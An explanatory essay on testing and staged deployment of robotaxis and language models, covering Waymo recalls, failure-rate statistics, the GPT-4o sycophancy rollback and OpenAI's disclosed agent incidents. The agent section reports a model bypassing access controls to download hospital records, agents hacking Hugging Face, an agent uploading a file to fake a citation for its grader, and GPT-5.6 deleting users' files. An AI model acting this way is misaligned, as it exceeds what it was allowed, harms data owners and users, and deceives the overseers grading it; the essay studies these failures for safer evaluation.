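The IMO plans to learn from use of the voluntary code before adopting a binding one. It expects to adopt the binding code by July 2030, and the code would enter into force in January 2032. But few crewless ships are operating, so experience will accumulate slowly. If 20 ships each had 1,000 encounters in a year without a collision, this record would rule out only collision rates above about 1.5 per 10,000 encounters. Authorities could learn more by collecting reports of near misses and of times when a person had to take over.

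### What language model developers disclose

Developers of leading language models usually publish a system card with a major release, describing the tests they ran, the main results and the safeguards they added. A system card can contain parts of a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why the test scores justify the release. Readers would need to know how the test requests compare with real ones, how often the graders make mistakes and what result would have delayed the release.

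Some developers also give outside testers early access. The developer normally decides how long the testers have, which version they test, and whether they can read the model's private reasoning or switch off its safeguards. These conditions limit what the testers can find. If they have time for 50,000 representative requests and see no failures, the failure rate could still be 6 in 100,000, which would mean 60,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. Testers could use importance sampling to look for rarer failures if they had access to the model's weights, but developers seldom allow outsiders that much access to their private models.

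Forecasts published before release are easier to check than general assurances. OpenAI registered predicted rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and later compared them with the rates in real conversations. An outside auditor could make that comparison more convincing by confirming both sets of figures without publishing users' conversations.

### Staged deployment as a way of buying evidence

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps that widen its use, with each step depending on the results of the last. The developer accepts some risk of failures in real use to get evidence that private testing couldn't provide.

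A formula much like Littlewood and Strigini's for failure-free hours gives a sense of the price. Suppose a system has a constant but unknown chance *p* of failing in each unit of use, such as a mile, and that before any use every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. Averaged over those values, the chance of *n* units without a failure is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

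The chance of *n* + *m* units without a failure is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a system with *n* clean units will complete *m* more:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After a million miles without a failure, the chance of a first failure would be about 50% over the next million miles and about 9% over the next 100,000.

Widening use in small steps lets the company stop after a failure, before a much larger fleet repeats it. Small steps don't make the first failure less likely overall. Going from one million miles to two million carries the same 50% risk whether the company does it in one step or ten.

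The percentages depend heavily on the prior. The table shows the chance of a first failure after a million clean miles, under four prior beliefs about the chance of failure per mile.

| Belief before any driving | If the record doubles | If the record grows by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 50% | 9% |
| Low and high values are more likely than middling ones (a Beta(½, ½) prior) | 29% | 5% |
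| Each tenfold range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion is equally likely | 11% | 1.5% |
| There is a 10% chance that the car never fails, and otherwise every value is equally likely | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |

The last row shows how easily a prior can produce false confidence. Most of the imperfect cars that this prior allows would be extremely unlikely to drive a million miles without a failure, so the calculated probability that the car is perfect is close to 1. But it is hardly credible that any car never fails, and adding a more realistic range of small failure rates to the prior would remove most of that confidence.

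A developer with strong design evidence could reasonably argue that the uniform prior is too pessimistic, because before any driving it assigns only a one in a million chance that the car fails less than once per million miles. Even so, the 50% figure is a reason not to treat a clean record as permission to expand tenfold.

The formula also assumes that future driving conditions will resemble past ones. A million miles without a failure in sunny Las Vegas provide little evidence of how the system will drive in Boston snow, so expansion to Boston should start small, however large the Las Vegas fleet is.

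### Choosing the size of each step

The damage from a new fault depends on how much the system is used before someone notices the fault and stops the system. Suppose a fault causes one crash per million miles, and a company needs ten days after the first crash to find the cause and stop its cars. In that time, a fleet driving 10,000 miles a day would average 0.1 further crashes, while one driving a million miles a day would average ten. A company can therefore justify expanding in larger steps if it learns to detect faults and stop its cars faster.

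The same reasoning applies to a language model that handles a billion requests a day. If the developer gives the new version to 1% of users, a failure that occurs once per million requests will happen about 10 times a day instead of 1,000. The developer should choose those users at random, because volunteers may use the model differently. The developer also has to find those 10 failures among 10 million replies.

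NHTSA's exemption for Zoox, which makes driverless taxis without steering wheels or pedals, illustrates the size of a real step. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Zoox is allowed to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. If it added them at an even rate and each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would pass a million miles in about seven weeks and reach 250 million by the end of the second year. NHTSA could therefore learn about ordinary crashes quite early. But even if there were no deaths in those two years, the fleet would fall just short of the 275 million death-free miles needed to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

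NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes another control besides the cap on vehicles. An exempted manufacturer receives an "operational authorization" based on what its vehicles can do now, and NHTSA can later widen it, for instance from slow driving in one area to more demanding conditions. This allows staged deployment, but the notice leaves the timing to NHTSA's judgement and sets out no general threshold for incident-free miles or crashes. The authorization applies only to vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, so a robotaxi with ordinary driving controls can avoid it.

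### Stopping rules and the failures that count

Developers should decide before each step what results would make them stop, because after a crash their staff will have strong incentives to dismiss it as unusual.

Suppose a company accepts 3 crashes per million miles. It could take a step of 100,000 miles and stop after two crashes, or a step of a million miles and stop after seven. Both rules would rarely stop a car that meets the target, but they differ greatly in how well they catch one that crashes more often.

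| True crashes per million miles | Chance of stopping within 100,000 miles | Chance of stopping within a million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 3% |
| 6 | 12% | 39% |
| 10 | 26% | 87% |

The shorter step exposes fewer people but provides much weaker evidence. A company could take several short steps and still build stronger evidence by adding up the crashes from all of them instead of restarting the count each time.

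The definition of a crash matters just as much. If the company left out half of all crashes because another driver was at fault, a car with 10 crashes per million miles would appear to have 5. Its chance of triggering the seven-crash rule would fall from 87% to 24%. To avoid this, the company could count every crash when applying the rule and consider fault only when deciding whether to resume.

Changes in reporting rules cause a similar problem. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that had seldom led to further action. From then until the end of the year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. Comparing that figure with earlier totals could overstate any improvement in safety.

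Crash counts also leave out other serious failures, such as a driverless car blocking an ambulance. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they give a faster warning, provided they are connected with crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research that tested possible warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

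That is a good result, but recognising a crash in a recording is easier than predicting which fleet will have more crashes. The measure would also miss a car that keeps its distance from other vehicles but doesn't detect pedestrians. A stopping rule can treat near misses as a reason to pause, but a low number of them is not enough to justify a large expansion.

### What to retest after an update

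After an update, the developer should at least rerun the fixed core of test cases and every case that has previously revealed a fault. It should also add hidden cases for the parts that changed and check whether any claim in the safety case is now out of date. For example, new cameras would require new detection tests even if the driving software stayed the same. A single model that does everything is harder to check after retraining, because any part of its behaviour may have changed.

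An updated version also needs to be tested in use, even if the old version has a good record. Suppose a car has a long clean record, and its developer is 95% sure that an update made nothing worse, but sees a 5% chance that it added a fault that causes 10 crashes per million miles. About 165,000 crash-free miles on the new version would reduce that 5% to 1%. If the possible fault caused only one crash per million miles, the same reduction would take 1.65 million crash-free miles. More miles on the old version would not help, because they would not test the update.

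A developer can also put the update on a random tenth of its cars and compare them with the rest. Both groups drive in the same weather and traffic, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the software. There will be too few rare crashes to compare, but the method works well for hard braking or unnecessary stops.

Regulators have to decide how much of this to check. A Dutch proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would control AI by auditing companies' processes for data, testing, changes and monitoring instead of approving each model update again. That seems sensible for frequent small updates, since requiring full approval could delay an urgent repair. But an audit can confirm that a company followed its procedure even when the procedure misses a fault. Requiring companies to report retest results and to release large updates to a small part of the fleet first would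 provide a further check.

Some faults may affect every vehicle at once. The European Commission has suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For a software fault, the plan could include returning to the previous version, which the developer would need to keep ready and test with current maps and other services.

### Testing on the public

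The main objection to staged deployment is that it experiments on people who never agreed to take part. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, can't opt out of encountering robotaxis. In a letter quoted by Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, an association of American truck drivers asked for policies based on rigorous oversight instead of "unverified assurances from industry".

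Developers can reply that no private test includes enough driving to measure a system's death rate, and that the software would change many times before a test fleet had driven that far. Waiting also prolongs avoidable harm if the new system is safer than the human drivers it would replace. Society accepts a similar risk with new human drivers, who gain most of their experience on public roads.

This reply is strong for rare failures, but a developer still has to find common ones first. No developer could justify discovering on a public street that its car hits pedestrians as often as Autoware did in the Michigan simulations. The reply also holds only if the developer learns from the exposure. A company that widens use without recording failures, or without a rule for stopping, imposes the risk and wastes much of the evidence.

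People who bear the risk also have a good claim to see the test results. InsideEVs' *Here's How Zoox's Robotaxi Safety Testing Will Work* reports that Zoox has published its safety testing framework, but that it is unclear whether the company will publish the results. Regulators could require companies to publish them before each expansion of use.

Staged deployment is least suitable when a single failure would be catastrophic or when nobody can withdraw the system. A robotaxi company can call its cars back to the depot after a crash, but a developer can't retrieve copies of a language model's weights once it has published them. The developer therefore has to gather its evidence before publication, for instance by first offering the model through a service it can shut down.

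## Failures that appeared only in use

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, owns its cars and can update the whole fleet in about two weeks. It has used such updates to correct several faults that appeared after release. It has to file a public report with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, for each safety recall, so these faults are among the best-documented failures of a learned system on public roads.

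### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that it deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature meant to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing either part alone might not have revealed the problem.

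Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then drove on. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the cause. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to issue a formal recall. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

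The filing doesn't describe how Waymo had tested the August release around school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a media report about a car that came out of a side street and drove around the front of a bus near children getting off. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo for all its related tests and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

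Nobody can convert the 19 passings into a failure rate without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars in Texas encountered. If they encountered 2,000, the rate would be about 1%, and roughly 300 representative test runs would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault. If they encountered 200,000, the same chance would have required more than 30,000 runs.

The update did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board, describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Investigators are also looking at a passing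 on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

In January the car behaved correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. Testing the driving software with only correct answers could not have revealed this failure.

### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

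Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. It blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software recognises these zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. As with the school buses, the filing doesn't describe the tests run before release.

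Seven entries in one day are unlikely to be a coincidence. If such entries happened independently at an average of one a week, the chance of seven on a given day would be about two in 10 billion. The cars ran the same software, so if one misinterpreted a closure, others were likely to do the same.

Testing is harder when every copy of a driving system makes the same mistakes. If 1,000 human drivers pass a badly marked closure and each has a 1% chance of driving in, about ten will. A driving system might instead misread 1% of closures but always treat the same closure the same way. If 1,000 cars run copies of that system, none will drive in at 99 closures out of 100, and all of them will drive in at the other one until somebody stops them. The average number of errors is the same, but a tester who stages one closure 1,000 times learns no more than by staging it once. The tester would need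 about 299 different closures to have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

### Emergency scenes

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter gives no number of incidents and names no company, so its evidence of how often this happens or what testing came before is much weaker than that in the recall filings. NHTSA announced no fix in the letter, but told developers to prioritize the problem and called them to meetings to explain their solutions.

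NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A single car may seldom meet one, but a large fleet will meet many. Fire crews cannot easily work around a stuck car, because, as NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman, they don't bring extra people to drive it away.

### How a fleet with these faults can crash less often

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

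Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of 736 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. With 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% because of chance alone. The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

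These findings do not conflict with the recalls. The crash data end in 2024, before the August 2025 release that caused the trouble with school buses, so the study covered earlier software. More importantly, crash counts do not include cars that pass a school bus or block an ambulance without hitting anyone.

Even if such faults caused crashes, an average over all driving would hardly show it. Two extra crashes in 50 million miles would raise Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 1.32 per million and lower the reduction from 68% to 67%. If both crashes had involved children getting off a bus, few people would consider that one-point change an adequate measure of the problem.

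In the January incident, five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). He may be right, but checking his claim would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter school buses.

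The figures for serious harm need more caution than the 68%. IIHS reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found injuries in 28% of the driverless crashes he compared, 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger on board, and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. He estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. The study provides almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers would average only about half a death in 50 million miles.

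### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Liu and colleagues argue that testers should not focus on rare situations, because over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They cite *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024).

The 90% figure isn't in that paper's main text, but it could be derived from two figures that are. About 5% of the automated-vehicle crashes happened at work zones or at the scene of an earlier traffic incident, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both from 100% leaves about 93%. For human drivers, the same calculation gives 79%, so most of their crashes happen in ordinary conditions too.

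The sample does not represent driverless cars well. Of its 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver to pay attention. In many others, a person was driving an automated car manually. The subtraction also counts rain as an ordinary condition, although 11% of the crashes happened in rain.

A place's share of crashes doesn't show how dangerous it is unless we also know its share of driving. If work zones and the sites of earlier incidents made up 1% of driving and 5% of crashes, they would be about five times as dangerous per mile as other places. Abdel-Aty and Ding found that the share of crashes in these places was nearly four times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers, though cars with driver-assistance systems had more of these crashes than automated cars did.

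It is also unclear which ordinary situations deserve more tests. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 548 crashes of automated cars with crashes of human-driven cars by place and time, and found that the odds that the car was turning were about twice as high in the automated crashes. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. He warns that the two results are not directly comparable, because he counted only driverless operation and separated this kind of turn from others.

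The conclusion that basic driving needs thorough testing is sound, but a failure can be rare even when the scene looks ordinary. The January school bus stopped in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road. When Autoware got stuck in a roundabout, only the exact position of another car was unusual. A tester who looks for rare failures only in fog, floods and road works would miss both failures.

### The GPT-4o update

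In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The updated model also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before release in unusual detail.

| Test | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Results generally looked good |
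| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, with no specific check for flattery |

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April because its quantitative results were good, even though testers felt vaguely uneasy about the model. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

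The flattery was not a rare failure. OpenAI gives no rate, but it calls the model "noticeably" more flattering, and a few hundred ordinary conversations might well have revealed the change if testers had measured it. A larger user trial would only have shown more precisely how much people liked the model.

The trial was also a poor check on the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also looks at in its user trials. A model that learns to win approval by flattery will do well on both the reward and the trial. OpenAI thinks this reward, along with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

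OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. It also intends to give more weight to expert testers. That seems right, but the case for these changes looks clearer in hindsight than it would have in April. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates also felt slightly off to someone and turned out to be harmless. If there were many, acting on every such comment would delay a lot of good releases.

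### An agent and the hospital data

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 reports of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one that OpenAI classed as critical. In June, an internal model doing a research task tried to get data from a government website, which blocked its request. The model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed records. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, but it then continued.

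OpenAI was grading the unreleased model on a task, but the model had access to the live internet, so the harm was real. The automated grader marked some of its responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging the break-in. If such grades feed into training, the model can learn that breaking in is rewarded. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that this kind of process may have led OpenAI's agents to hack the AI company Hugging Face in an earlier case.

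Forlini reports that OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading for misbehaviour and extended its monitoring to all such work. The monitoring may matter most, because OpenAI did not learn of three of the four June incidents it disclosed that week until August or September.

Another agent was told to include a web citation with its answer, but it solved the problem with a program. It uploaded a file so that it would have something to cite, as Forlini reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). A grader that checked only for a correct answer and a citation would have given it full marks.

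Harm can also occur after release even when testing has revealed the risk. After GPT-5.6's release, several developers reported that it had deleted their files and databases without permission, although OpenAI had warned of such risks, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

### Why the tests missed these failures

Only one of the two companies, OpenAI, has explained what its pre-release tests showed, so the causes given here for the cars' failures are partly guesswork.

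| Cause | Clearest case | Other possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| The tests lacked the scenario | GPT-4o, which had no release test for flattery | Some emergency scenes |
| The tests had only an easier form of it | Flooded roads, if Waymo tested them mainly at low speed | School buses, if the tests ended once the car had stopped |
| The score did not count the harm | The hospital data | GPT-4o's user trial |
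| Many copies acted alike | Seven cars entering construction zones in one day | GPT-4o, which gave millions of people the same flattery |

Another Waymo recall, in May 2026, involved flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed down when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable on a higher-speed road, but did not always stop. They would have passed a test that checked only whether they detected the water.

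The remedy depends on the cause. If the tests lacked the scenario, testers need to add it. If the score did not capture the failure, they need a new measure, which they can sometimes apply to existing recordings. If all copies of the system act alike, testers need more varied cases and the company needs a way to stop the whole fleet quickly.

None of these cases is clearly one where the developer had the right test but ran it too few times. The school-bus fault might be, but determining that would require knowing the number of encounters.

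### Turning a failure into tests

The developer should first reproduce the failure with the software that caused it. For the school buses, this means replaying the recorded encounter in simulation with the August release. If the car never drives on in these replays, the simulation lacks something important, and a pass by the repaired software is not evidence that the repair worked. If the old software fails in 30% of replays, nine replays of the new version without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than 30%.

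Agent failures are harder to reproduce because the result may depend on what a website returned that day. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public reports usually leave out useful but sensitive details, such as the agent's reasoning and browser history. Without these details, an outsider can write a similar test but can't know whether it captures the same failure.

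The next step is to vary the encounter. A tester could have the car approach from behind the bus, from the opposite direction or from a side street, with or without another vehicle waiting. The tester could also vary the pattern of lights (three options), the length of the stop (three options) and whether a remote assistant answers correctly, wrongly or not at all. These variations give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 test cases. The January failure falls under the last variation, the remote assistant's response. According to Claims Journal, Waymo has met the Austin school district to review the collection of data on light patterns and conditions. That data could supply realistic values for some of the other variations.

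Testers then add the whole family of cases to the course, keeping some hidden so that developers can't tune the software to them. Crash reports can show which families are missing. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives rules that sort California's reports into 24 types of situation with 98.1% accuracy. This method works only for crashes, so it would not have identified the school bus cases.

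To decide how wide the family should be, testers need to explain why the course missed the failure. Waymo's measures after the Phoenix events did not prevent those in the Bay Area a month later, where the cars drove between cones instead of past signs. The school-bus and construction recalls may belong to one family. In the school-bus case, keeping out of a bus's way took priority over staying stopped. In the construction case, avoiding other hazards may have taken priority over keeping out of a closed lane. After the school-bus recall in December, a tester could already have looked for other situations in which two reasonable aims conflict, such as a fire engine approaching from behind while a police officer signals the car to wait.

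### What incident reports leave out

The cases in this section can't show what share of faults testing catches, because they include only failures that the tests missed. Suppose one developer's system starts with 100 faults and testing finds 95, while another's starts with five and testing finds none. Both developers release systems with five faults, so their incident records may look the same even though the first developer's tests are far better.

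Developers could estimate that share by running old versions with known faults through the current course and counting how many faults it finds. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it checked whether its audit would have caught calculator hacking. The result would probably make the course look more effective than it is, because the known faults are the ones somebody has already noticed.

Whether a failure is noticed depends partly on luck. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, but few other road users carry equipment that would document a robotaxi's mistakes. OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that public material about an incident is often too sparse to interpret easily. A company with many published incidents may therefore have worse systems, better monitoring or more honest reporting.

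The rarest failures are the least likely to appear in such a collection. A company can investigate a pattern like thirteen freeway entries in six weeks. But a fault that causes one strange crash a year across a fleet may look like an isolated accident each time, and the software may have changed before the next one.
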